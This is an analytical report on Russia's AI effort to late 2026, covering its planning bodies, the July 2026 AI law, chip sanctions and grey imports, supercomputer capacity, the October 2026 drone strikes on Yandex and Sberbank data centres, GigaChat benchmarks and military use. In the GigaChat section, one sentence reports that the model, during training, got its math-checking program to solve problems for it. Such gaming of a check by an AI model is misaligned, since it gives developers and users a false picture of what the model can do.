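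At the AI Journey conference on 19 November 2025, Putin called for a headquarters to run the whole AI field. TASS's *Putin orders creation of national plan for implementation of generative AI* reports that he also told the government and the regions to write a national plan for adopting generative AI. The Kremlin published his detailed instructions in January 2026. CNews, a Russian technology news site, reports that the plan was due by 1 June and was to include measures to raise demand for Russian models. The government was also to give priority to AI when it ranked the regions on digital progress for 2026, so regions that neglected AI would rank lower.

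Putin set up the headquarters as a presidential commission on 26 February 2026. Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, became its co-chairs. Its members included the defence minister, the finance minister, the head of Sberbank and the director of the FSB, the domestic security service, according to Meduza (2026). RBC lists defence and state security, a subject the public 2019 strategy had avoided, among the areas where the commission is to work out how to introduce AI.

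On 6 March the prime minister added a government subcommittee under Grigorenko to do the operational work. Its tasks include writing criteria for Russian AI models and planning state support for the industry. Every region was also to have a task force under its governor. KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the result a unified three-tier system.

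Putin returned to the plan at a Kremlin meeting on 10 April. He told the government and the regions to draw up a programme for introducing AI in every field and to complete it by 2030, as Kommersant reported a month later. The June deadline seems to have passed without result, because on 26 November Putin proposed to "approve" a national action plan. Kommersant paraphrases him as proposing to adjust the plan, which would mean that one already existed, but other outlets quote him as saying "approve". He may also have meant a new, broader document. According to Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*, the commission is now to prepare both the plan and the updated strategy.

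By then Putin had dismissed Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who ran most of the system. The dismissal came on 22 October, and Putin later removed him from the commission and brought in another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko. Expert reports that Grigorenko became a deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board in November. Sberbank makes a Russian model, and Grigorenko had been writing the rules for such models. Central control has grown, but so far it has produced more bodies and instructions than finished plans.

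### Does the strategy run to 2030 or 2036?

In both decrees the strategy ends in 2030. In November 2026, however, Putin proposed updating a strategy that he described as "designed to run until 2036". The Russian sentence, which appears in Vedomosti's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* (2026), reads as though the later date already applied. (Vedomosti's opening line gives 2026 instead of 2036, evidently a slip.) In English, the state agency TASS's *Putin proposes updating Russia’s national strategy for AI development through 2036* leaves the point open, while its *IN BRIEF* has him "extending it through 2036", which suggests that the later date is new.

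Kommersant's report of the same speech still described the document as a strategy to 2030, last updated in 2024. There is no sign that a decree moved the end date between February 2024 and November 2026. A speech cannot move it either, because the new AI law requires the president to approve the strategy formally. The change is therefore only a proposal, made on 26 November 2026, and the end date remains 2030 until Putin signs a new version.

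The later date probably comes from general Russian planning. The government's overall plan for national goals, *Единый план по достижению национальных целей развития Российской Федерации до 2030 года*, has a subtitle that extends its outlook to 2036. Putin's January instructions also used 2030 and 2036 for a plan to build data centres. He or his speechwriters may have applied the usual dates to AI before anyone had changed the document.

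An extension would give officials six more years to meet goals that Russia is likely to miss in 2030. Putin did not say which targets would move.

### The law of July 2026

Russia's first law devoted to AI went through parliament quickly. The State Duma, the lower house, adopted it on 8 July 2026, and Putin signed it on 26 July. An earlier draft was far broader, and Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a presidential council on civil law criticised it. The final text is a framework that mostly offers incentives to developers.

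The law applies only to what it calls large foundation models. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, such a model must have at least one billion parameters, be usable for many tasks, serve as a basis for other software, and perform intellectual tasks about as well as a human or better. The law does not cover a bank's system for scoring borrowers, regardless of how much harm the system's mistakes might do.

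One billion parameters is a low threshold, since models of that size can run on a good smartphone. Training one on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 1 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10²² FLOP. The July 2026 monitor of digital law from the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economic research institute, mentions an American proposal to regulate "frontier models" above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than a thousand times higher. The American proposal targets models that might be dangerous because of their power, while the Russian law covers almost any general-purpose model and then distinguishes between models by their origin.

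Russia's commitments depend on two categories of AI model, "sovereign" and "national". To qualify for either, a model must have a Russian developer in which the Russian state, or Russian citizens without a second nationality, control more than half the votes. The model must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. It must also pass a check that it complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

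The developer of a sovereign model must carry out every stage of the work itself and be able to repeat the whole process, including training. For a national model, a Russian developer only has to determine and modify the essential characteristics, and it may use openly licensed foreign components. Developers may train both kinds on foreign data, according to the Gaidar Institute.

A Russian company could therefore plausibly download a foreign open-weight model, adapt it, host it in Moscow and have it recognised as national. Whether it can depends on which characteristics the government decides are essential. The rules may also allow foreign hardware, since Pepeliaev Group's list of requirements covers a data centre's location and ownership but not who made its chips. The Gaidar Institute reads the sovereign category more strictly, as a ban on all foreign software and infrastructure, so the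 government may need to rule on this.

Only sovereign and national models can receive the state support that the law provides, according to Firm.One, a Russian law firm. Their developers may train on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely available. The government can also reserve certain uses for these models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) links this power to "sensitive" areas such as state information systems. The Gaidar Institute expects the reserved areas to include the public sector and critical infrastructure. In return, developers must secure their models, set rules for operating them and keep technical documentation.

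The law leaves the procedure for the values check to the government, and it is not yet clear how the check will work. Grigorenko said that the law sets out criteria for the models and that it was important to give Russian AI "its own color", but the Gaidar Institute points out that the criteria for values do not exist yet. It warns that developers cannot tell in advance whether they will pass, and that giving officials wide discretion creates opportunities for corruption. Testing is also technically difficult, because a model that passes a fixed set of questions may still give an unpatriotic answer when a user rephrases one of them.

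The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The developers' duties, the rules on labelling AI-generated content and the two model categories take effect on 1 March 2027, so no model can hold either status before then. The labelling rules require large platforms to let users mark AI-generated content, but do not require users to mark it.

According to the Czech public news channel ČT24, the state-controlled oil company Rosneft called the strict version, which would require that only Russian companies develop and train the models, technically unfeasible. Rosneft said Russia lacked the computing infrastructure and enough relevant data in Russian. ČT24 dates the warning to spring 2025, which may be a year too early, since the draft law seems to have appeared in March 2026.

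Rosneft's objection is credible because the company has close ties to the Kremlin and little to gain from belittling Russian technology, although as a large customer it would rather not have to buy expensive or inferior models. The national category addresses much of its complaint, which may or may not have influenced the category. The sovereign category does not, and it may stay nearly empty unless the government interprets it broadly.

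### Targets, money and results

Nearly all the evidence of progress comes from the Russian state. The table labels official claims, statistics and plans accordingly.

| Commitment | Target | Latest position | Source of the latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to GDP | 11.2 trillion roubles by 2030 (0.2 trillion in 2022) | Over 1 trillion by May 2024 | Official claim by Chernyshenko, in TASS |
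| Organisations' spending on AI | 850 billion roubles by 2030 (123 billion in 2022) | 281.4 billion in 2025 | Official statistics, in the Gaidar Institute's monitor |
| Russian processors | Equal to foreign ones by 2024 | Still dependent on imported hardware in 2024 | Official admission, in Werner |
| Federal AI project | No outcome target given with the budget | 24.1 billion roubles from the budget, 5.1 billion from elsewhere | Official funding figure, Russia's national AI portal |
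| National plan for AI | Approval by 1 June 2026 | Putin proposed approving a plan in November 2026 | President's instructions and speech, in CNews and TASS |

The GDP target is the most impressive and the least reliable. By official figures, each rouble that organisations spent on AI in 2022 corresponded to about 1.6 roubles of GDP, while the 2030 targets imply about 13. Chernyshenko's figure would mean that AI's contribution grew fivefold in about two years, although spending rose by only a little over half between 2022 and 2024. Officials may be adding up gains over several years. That would make both numbers less strange, but it would also make the target less ambitious than it sounds.

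The spending target looks much easier to reach. The Gaidar Institute calculates that spending grew by an average of 31.8 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025 and would reach 1.12 trillion roubles in 2030 at that pace. Growth of about 25 per cent a year from the 2025 level would meet the target. The institute's calculation does not adjust for inflation, and it combines a 2022 figure from the strategy with later figures from the state statistics service, so the true trend may be slower.

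State funding is less clear. Putin's January instructions asked the central bank, Sberbank, Yandex and others to work out how much a full set of Russian AI technologies would cost and who would pay. In November he was still proposing a system of public-private partnerships to finance AI and energy projects, according to RIA Novosti Crimea. CSET's 2019 complaint about the missing budget therefore still partly applies. The public documents do not show a large, identifiable sum for training models, which would be the first evidence to look for of a serious attempt to reach the frontier, though secret military spending could hide some of it.

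The fastest-rising spending figure is a poor measure of such an attempt. It covers what organisations spend on adopting and using AI, so a factory that installs a foreign open-weight model on its own servers can help Russia meet the target just as well as one that pays for GigaChat.

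## How much computing power can Russia get and keep?

Russia still obtains AI chips, but far fewer than frontier training needs, and its own factories cannot make up the difference. Since October 2026 it has also had to protect the chips it owns from Ukrainian drones. Nobody outside Russia knows its total computing power, because part of the chip trade is hidden, but it is much easier to work out what its known machines could train.

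### What the sanctions cut off

Before 2022, two Russian companies, MCST and Baikal Electronics, designed processors for servers and personal computers. MCST's Elbrus line used its own architecture, and the Baikal line used one from the British company ARM. TSMC made both lines in Taiwan. TSMC suspended shipments immediately after the invasion of Ukraine, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, and more than 300,000 finished or partly finished processors stayed in Taiwan.

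In June 2022 the Taiwanese government banned exports to Russia of processors that run faster than 25 megahertz or have arithmetic units wider than 32 bits. Desktop computers passed 25 megahertz in the early 1990s, so the ban covers practically every modern processor. Russian designers could not easily switch to another manufacturer, because each has its own rules for laying out circuits and the chip would have to be redesigned almost from the beginning. Chinese factories have also refused the work because they fear US secondary sanctions, which penalize firms in third countries for trading with a sanctioned state. Maksut Shadayev, Russia's digital minister, admitted in December 2022 that no plant in Russia could make these processors.

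This hurt Russia's plans for domestic servers more than AI training, because Elbrus and Baikal chips are general-purpose processors and Russian companies already relied on Nvidia's accelerators to train models. They can no longer legally obtain those either. American export restrictions cover Nvidia's A100 (introduced in 2020), its successor the H100, and any system that contains either chip, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*, which cites Nvidia's filings to investors.

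Russian factories are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The state plans to master 28-nanometre production by 2030, which Sokolov describes as technology from 2011. (The figure loosely indicates transistor size, and smaller is better.) Even if Russia meets that schedule, its manufacturing process will be several generations older than the 7-nanometre one TSMC used to make the A100, a chip from 2020.

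Russia's recorded imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Atlantic Council cites. The figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, so the true fall was probably smaller. But Russia probably fell further behind other countries than the figure suggests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in February 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). At that rate, Russia's share of the world's compute would have kept shrinking even if smugglers had restored its imports to their old level.

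### Grey imports

Russian buyers usually get around the sanctions by paying an intermediary in a country that does not enforce them to buy the hardware legally and send it on. Accelerators suit this trade well because a single crate can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Russia Program calls grey imports realistic but unstable, and says data centres built this way cost more and work less reliably than those in countries without sanctions.

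The largest publicly known shipments of AI servers to Russia seem to have come from India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, had shipped 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August of that year. They were worth about $300 million, or about $270,000 each. Each server can hold eight high-end accelerators from Nvidia or another maker, so the shipments contained almost 8,900 accelerators if every server was full. It is not publicly known who runs the servers or whether anyone has connected them into one system.

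In December 2025 the Russian company Delta Computers presented its Delta Sprut XL as the country's most powerful AI platform. The datasheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators, which exporters may not send to Russia, as Sokolov found. In May 2025 the company's founder, Andrey Chernyshev, had said, "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". He described the Russian contribution as the server's design, which fits more accelerators onto a board than usual. The datasheet is good evidence that Delta expected to get H200s, but it does not show how many it got or what it paid, and a company that could get only a few dozen might have published the same datasheet.

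Smuggling works better for running AI models than for training large ones. A bank can run a staff chatbot on a few servers, and it hardly matters if the next batch has different chips. Training a large model requires thousands of similar accelerators in one place, connected by a very fast network, because they constantly exchange results and all have to wait for the slowest. Such a cluster is harder to assemble and repair when the chips are bought through many small deals.

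Russian developers confirm that they are short of chips. The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike* reports that Sberbank names chip imports as the industry's main bottleneck. It also says that Russian developers are only six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones, which is hard to reconcile with the lag of three to five years estimated at the Higher School of Economics. The claim about chips is easier to believe because Mint, summarising New York Times reporting from November 2026, also says that Russian developers depend on American and Chinese hardware and find it increasingly difficult and expensive to obtain.

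### What Yandex's supercomputers could train

Russia's best-documented AI machines are Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, three supercomputers that Yandex built in 2020 and 2021, before the sanctions. The chip counts and power figures below come from Yandex's *Supercomputers* and from *Chervonenkis*, *Galushkin* (2021) and *Lyapunov* (2021) on ICT.Moscow, a Moscow city technology portal. The 2026 ranks come from CNews.

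| Machine | Site until October 2026 | Nvidia A100 chips | Power draw | TOP500 rank, November 2021 | TOP500 rank, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | 1,592 | 583 kW | 19 | 101 |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | 1,088 | 330 kW | 36 | 134 |
| Lyapunov | Sasovo | 1,096 | 323 kW | 40 | 161 |

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, as assumed earlier for the H100, Chervonenkis's 1,592 A100s can manage about 1,592 × 312 trillion × 0.4, or 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Over a year that comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the training run calculated earlier for a model with 70 billion parameters.

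Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025. The Chervonenkis supercomputer would need about 80 years to do that much computation. It would need a little over three years for a training run the size of GPT-4's, which is usually estimated at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The calculation assumes that the machine runs only this job, continuously and without faults. The guess about utilisation does not change the result much. At 50 per cent the 80 years would fall to 64, and at 30 per cent they would rise to 106. If Yandex could run all three supercomputers as one, the larger job would take about 34 years and the smaller one 16 months. It probably could not do this efficiently. According to CNews, a source told the Russian edition of Forbes that the three are independent systems, not one cluster.

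Yandex certainly has more compute than these three machines. Valery Stromov, who runs its Alice assistant, told Forbes in September 2026 that the company automatically switches servers to training at night, when fewer people are asking questions. Nobody outside Yandex knows how much this adds. Even with ten times Chervonenkis's capacity, Yandex would need eight years for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

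The Indian shipments matter more to the total. If all 8,900 accelerators were H100s and one company owned them and joined them into a single cluster, a GPT-4-size training run would take about two months and a Grok 4-size run about four and a half years. So Russia may well have enough hardware, if somebody gathered it together, to repeat what American companies did in 2022, but what they did in 2025 still looks out of reach.

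A model's quality also depends on more than the size of its training run, because developers have learned to get more from each operation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the model size and amount of training data it published, and V3 was better than the original GPT-4 at most tasks. Chervonenkis could do a run of that size in about six months. The Russia Program therefore goes too far in saying that Russian companies can adapt models on small clusters but cannot train them from scratch, since they can train decent ones slowly. But such a run would occupy the country's best machine for half a year, and developers need many trial runs before the final one, so they have strong reasons to start from someone else's model.

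Yandex's three supercomputers together have the computing power of about 1,200 H100 chips. The two largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have the equivalent of more than 2.1 million, according to ITPro. That is nearly 1,800 times as much.

### The ranking that everyone quotes

Chervonenkis was the world's 19th most powerful supercomputer in November 2021, and many reports still described it that way after the Ukrainian strikes. It had fallen to 25th by November 2022 (TOP500, 2022), 79th by June 2025 (The Moscow Times, 2025) and 101st by June 2026. Its speed stayed at 21.53 petaflops, or quadrillion operations a second, while other owners built faster machines. A machine needs 22.74 petaflops to enter the top 100 in the November 2026 list, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим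 китайским сюрпризом*, so Chervonenkis remains outside it.

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve linear equations at 64-bit precision, a measure that suits physics and engineering better than AI. It also omits most of the largest AI data centres. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* explains that most new hardware now goes into those centres rather than traditional supercomputers. A country could therefore drop down the list while its AI capacity grew, and a smuggled cluster would not appear on it.

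A leading Russian specialist agrees with the list, at least for scientific computing. Sergei Abramov, a corresponding member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, said in late 2025 that Russia was about 13.5 years behind the United States in supercomputing. He counted only five machines in Russia still in the TOP500, all of them bought abroad (CNews, *Китайский суперкомпьютер без GPU стал самым мощным в мире, обогнав американский*, 2026). He said Russia had stopped building its own supercomputers in 2014.

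### Nuclear power for data centres

Putin often presents electricity as Russia's advantage in AI. At AI Journey in November 2025 he said that Russia would build 38 nuclear power units in less than two decades, mainly in the Urals, Siberia and the Far East. Together they would have almost as much capacity as all the reactors Russia runs now. Nuclear Engineering International reports that he also promised mass production of small nuclear plants, both floating and on land, and more data centres beside the largest existing nuclear plants. He repeated the call for large and small plants a year later, according to Kommersant.

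Russia has enough electricity for its data centres, but it is short of sites and grid connections near its two biggest cities. The Russia Program reports that data centres had about 2.6 gigawatts of grid-connected capacity in April 2024, roughly 1 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Large banks said later that year that finding land for a 60-megawatt site in Moscow or St Petersburg could take up to three years, and the price of rack space in Moscow rose by 35 per cent in 2024.

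AI training uses very little of this power because Russia has so few chips. Yandex's three supercomputers together draw about 1.2 megawatts. According to Yandex's *Energy efficiency*, the whole company, including its offices and warehouses, used 595,863 megawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 68 megawatts. One 60-megawatt site could power nearly fifty sets of these three machines.

To do the Grok 4-size run in three months on A100s, Russia would need about 515,000 of them, under the assumptions used above. Chervonenkis draws about 366 watts per chip, so that many chips would draw some 190 megawatts before cooling. That is about 7 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity in 2024, and one large reactor could supply it several times over. Extra electricity would not shorten the 80 years the run would take on Chervonenkis, because it would not make the chips faster.

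Cheap power makes up slightly for poor chips. Older and weaker accelerators use more electricity for each operation, and a country with spare electricity can run more of them, but it still needs a supply of chips. China also has chip factories, so it could respond to American restrictions with LineShine, a supercomputer built from Chinese-designed processors that reached the top of the TOP500 in June 2026.

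The nuclear plan also suits training AI models better than running them for users. As Putin said, users need answers in fractions of a second, which favours data centres close to them. Training can happen anywhere, including near a remote Siberian reactor, but Russia lacks the hardware for it. The programme will take almost two decades, longer than several generations of chips will last. It may serve Russia's long-term need to run AI across the economy, but it can do little about the present gap in frontier AI.

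### The strikes of October 2026

In October 2026 Ukraine hit five Russian data centres in eleven days. Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centres since 23 September and had damaged or destroyed those of at least eight companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the Ukrainian strikes, but he mentioned the Russian attacks on data centres and said, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion", The Free Press Journal reports.

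Drones first struck Sasovo, in the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow, on the night of 7 October. They started a fire at the Yandex data centre that housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Yandex shut down the whole site. The data centre stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that Britain has sanctioned for its work for the arms industry. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* said the factory might have been the target. That became less likely when drones hit two more Yandex data centres within three days.

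On 9 October they struck Kaluga, south-west of Moscow, where Yandex said several modules of its data centre were "completely disabled". On the night of 10 October they struck Vladimir, east of the capital, where Galushkin is located. Yandex again stopped the whole site. Centrum.cz reported that satellite images published by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL showed hits on five of the site's nine buildings.

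On 14 October a drone hit Sberbank's data centre and AI hub at Balakovo, in the Saratov region on the Volga. Four days later another drone hit a data centre in St Petersburg that serves VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. VKontakte's owner, VK, said its services were working normally, Vedomosti reports. Sberbank has said little about the damage, according to an AP report in The New Indian Express.

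According to AP, Yandex had practised for losing one data centre, but not three in four days. A person familiar with its systems told The Bell, an independent Russian news outlet, that the company could cope without one, would have serious problems without two and might lose core services without three. That account, also relayed in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, proved about right. Payments, taxi orders and food deliveries failed, as did the websites of shops and banks that rented space in Yandex's cloud. Arbitration courts reportedly had to postpone sittings.

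### Soot and the supercomputers

A drone carries a fairly small charge and a data centre is a large building, so the explosions alone would probably have spared most of the servers. The worst damage estimates assume that smoke damaged servers too. T-invariant, an independent Russian science publication, argued that Yandex's cooling system had spread the smoke. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarises T-invariant's investigation.

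Most data centres cool their air with refrigeration, which uses a lot of power. Direct free cooling uses fans to draw in outside air, pass it over the hot servers and blow it out again. This suits the Russian climate and saves a lot of electricity. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* says that free cooling helps the company's newest site, near Vladimir, use only about 10 per cent more power than its computers need. According to Yandex's own figures for 2021, the extra power was about 15 per cent at the older Vladimir site and at Sasovo, compared with 26 per cent across all its data centres.

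In a fire, the same fans can pull smoke through the racks. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so a film of soot on a circuit board can cause short circuits. Soot can also carry acids that keep corroding the metal for weeks. A fire at one end of a building could therefore ruin equipment at the other. T-invariant thought that this had happened on a large scale, that cleaning the servers could take half a year, and that replacing the A100s would take years under sanctions.

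Other observers were just as pessimistic. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, told AP he was not sure Yandex could repair the damage in a year, "or even at all". A former head of Yandex in Ukraine estimated for RFE/RL that the company had lost at least half of its computing power. As far as is known, none of these people had been inside the buildings after the strikes, and satellite images show the roofs but not the servers beneath them.

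In late October Yandex contradicted earlier claims, Kommersant reports. It said that all three supercomputers had escaped damage, that it had already moved them to new sites, and that they would soon go back to running its services and training language models. It gave no restart date, and no outsider has confirmed its account.

Yandex's claim is quite plausible, even though the company has obvious reasons to reassure customers, investors and the Kremlin, and to keep quiet about what Ukraine achieved. Chervonenkis consists of 199 servers, which might fill a few rows in a hall built for tens of thousands, and if the fire and smoke missed those rows, a crew could move them in days. The company also admitted other losses that it would have preferred to hide, including some customers' data. The soot theory is a good explanation of how the supercomputers could have been ruined, but there is no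 direct evidence that they were. For now it is reasonable to think that Yandex saved most of them and that they were out of use for at least several weeks. A restart that outsiders could verify, or a large new model trained from scratch, would be better evidence than either side has offered.

### Repairs, and the price of staying in Russia

Yandex restored its main services by the end of October, much faster than the more pessimistic experts had expected. In a 2 December broadcast summarised by Vedomosti, its engineers said they had opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that usually takes months, and that users could again access 99.99 per cent of the files on its storage service. According to ServerNews, Shadayev said Yandex had moved key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance and that his ministry had helped it find more sites.

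The strikes destroyed some of Yandex's hardware, though the fate of its supercomputers is unclear. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that the company recovered 97.16 per cent of the cloud customers' data affected by the strikes and lost the other 2.84 per cent because of wrecked equipment and missing backups. The new zone shows that Yandex found working servers elsewhere, but this is little indication of whether the burnt halls are back in use.

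Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service claimed in *Data Centers in russia Are Failing En Masse* (April 2026) that batteries, generators and cooling systems 10 to 15 years old were already breaking down in smaller Russian data centres, and that sanctions and the cost of the war kept owners from replacing them properly. Ukraine has a strong reason to exaggerate this because it is at war with Russia. But all such equipment wears out eventually, and each strike adds to the demand for the same scarce parts.

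The remaining AI machines are hard to protect. Of Russia's six largest supercomputers, T-invariant thought only Sberbank's two, at Skolkovo on the edge of Moscow, were relatively safe from drones. The newer one, Christofari Neo, has a little over 700 A100s, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia*. That is fewer than half as many as Chervonenkis has. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told AP that Russia is too large to put strong air defences around every data centre, refinery and arms factory.

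The state has responded mostly by giving data centre owners more duties. In late August, before the strikes, Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. On 2 November he ordered commercial data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for approved services that must keep running during attacks and internet shutdowns. This is sensible for a country at war, but it ties up a tenth of commercial capacity in a market that was already short of space.

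Companies could escape the drones by moving their computers abroad. Interest in Kazakh data centres has grown since the strikes, and two industry sources told Kommersant that some firms had already begun to move, TechRadar reports. Russian companies have also talked to the government about building in other "friendly" countries. But Russia's rules require them to keep much of their data at home, and a developer that wants state support under the new AI law must keep the servers that run its AI for users in Russia, within reach of the drones. It may be able to train its models abroad, depending on how the government writes the detailed rules, though a cluster in Kazakhstan would again be one that a foreign government could shut down.

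## What does Russia build without frontier models?

Russia cannot train frontier models with the accelerators it is known to have, so its companies and armed forces mostly compete in applied AI, using adequate models in banks, ministries and weapons. The language models that Sberbank and Yandex make for this purpose lag some way behind foreign ones. Russia's drones are more original, although they depend on foreign software and chips.

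### GigaChat and Yandex's models

Sberbank (Sber) released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026, at the conference where Putin revised his remark about the master of the world. Vedomosti reports that it is the largest Russian language model, with 708 billion parameters. Its weights are open under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, according to Antipov (2026) in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*. US sanctions on the bank still limit who can use the model.

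GigaChat 4 took less compute to train than its total parameter count suggests. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) describes a design with 256 "experts", or specialised blocks, plus one that every token passes through. Each token uses only a few of the experts, so training compute depends on the roughly 41 billion parameters active at a time. If Sber used 15 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example, the run took 6 × 41 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 took roughly 135 times as much. Experts told Vedomosti that GigaChat 4 cost 4 to 6 billion roubles to develop, or about $50 million to $73 million. That is at most about 2 per cent of what Russian organisations spent on AI in 2025.

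Size is also a poor guide to quality. Sber's earlier flagship, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, had 702 billion parameters, while its successor in July 2026, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, had only 432 billion. Sber said the smaller model wrote and checked code more reliably (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*).

Sber calls GigaChat's architecture its own, but its arrangement of 256 experts plus one shared expert matches that of DeepSeek's V3, so Sber's engineers probably borrowed from published Chinese designs. GigaChat 4 is a different size from V3, so it cannot simply be DeepSeek's trained model under a new name. The published files show the design but not where Sber trained the model or on whose chips. Yandex has a weaker claim to a wholly Russian model, since by Peskov's account its platform began with foreign technology.

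Sber reports that GigaChat 4 scores 86 points for conversation in Russian, 87 for general tasks and 85 for programming. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, these scores put it among the leading open models, in a comparison with China's DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM and France's Mistral. The comparison leaves out the best American models, which are closed. The figures are Sber's own, as Faisal points out, and the categories are too broad to match with other developers' results. Anyone with enough hardware can now test the model independently. iXBT adds that during training GigaChat 4 got the program that was checking its mathematics to solve the problems instead, which is a reason to distrust a model's scores on its developer's tests.

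*GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, a description of the July model published under ai-sage, the name Sber uses for its open models, includes results from SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to repair real software, and Terminal-Bench 2, which sets it tasks on a computer's command line. Sber claimed that the model came close on several measures to China's DeepSeek V3.2, released seven months earlier in December 2025, Mitchell reports. For comparison with an American model, Sber used OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, in three head-to-head tests. Two of the three models Sber compared scored above 60 in all three tests. Peskov said in July 2026 that Russian models could not compete with American ones, so if the scores are percentages of contests won against GPT-5, as the tests' names suggest, the tests probably reward good conversation in Russian more than difficult reasoning.

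The table compares Sber's results for small models, using figures from ai-sage's *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B*. Higher scores are better in both tests.

| Model | Developer | Arena Hard Logs V3 | Validator SBS Pollux | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Alibaba, China | 61.5 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| GigaChat-3.1-Lightning | Sber, Russia | 46.7 | 55.7 | 51.2 |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | Google, United States | 38.7 | 34.0 | 36.4 |
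| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | Yandex, Russia | 17.9 | 10.3 | 14.1 |

Sber had a strong incentive to choose tests that favored its own model, so that model's loss to a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters is believable. Yandex's poor result is less trustworthy because a competitor ran the test. The test also used Yandex's 8-billion-parameter "Lite" model, so it doesn't show how well Yandex's best model performs. Gemma is likewise a small, free model, far from Google's best.

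GigaChat seems to trail the best Chinese open-weight models by several months to a year, on tests that Sber picked. That is much less than the three to five years estimated at the Higher School of Economics, and closer to the six to nine months that Russian developers claim. The gap to the closed American models must be wider, though these scores do not show by how much. Sber more or less concedes that it is following. Its announcement, published by Business Standard as *Sber Unveils Next Generation of GigaChat 4, Models Capable of Operating Autonomously* (2026), says the model can work for hours without a user but adds that leading foreign models can already do this.

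The compact GigaChat 4 37B may be more useful than the flagship to a country short of accelerators. Sber says it runs on one or two graphics cards, so a ministry or factory could run it on its own premises.

### Trying things in combat

In 2026, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published two detailed reports on how the Russian military uses AI, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. She followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, including closed groups of engineers and volunteers, and compared the posts with official documents and Ukrainian soldiers' accounts.

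Bondar concludes that Russia is not competing in frontier AI. Its developers adapt open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, the French Mistral, and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, instead of training large models from scratch. This seems slightly too broad, given GigaChat. In the command report, she writes more precisely that large Russian organisations tend to use GigaChat or YandexGPT, while start-ups and research groups choose the foreign models.

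Bondar's evidence that the military uses these language models is thinner than the report's summary implies. The summary says that Russian developers "actively adapt" Mistral, Qwen and Llama for military use. The main text relies largely on trends in the civilian job market, and Bondar finds no public evidence of formal partnerships between the big Russian technology companies and the Defence Ministry. Her prediction that the armed forces will draw on the same tools as civilian firms is sensible, but it doesn't show that they already do.

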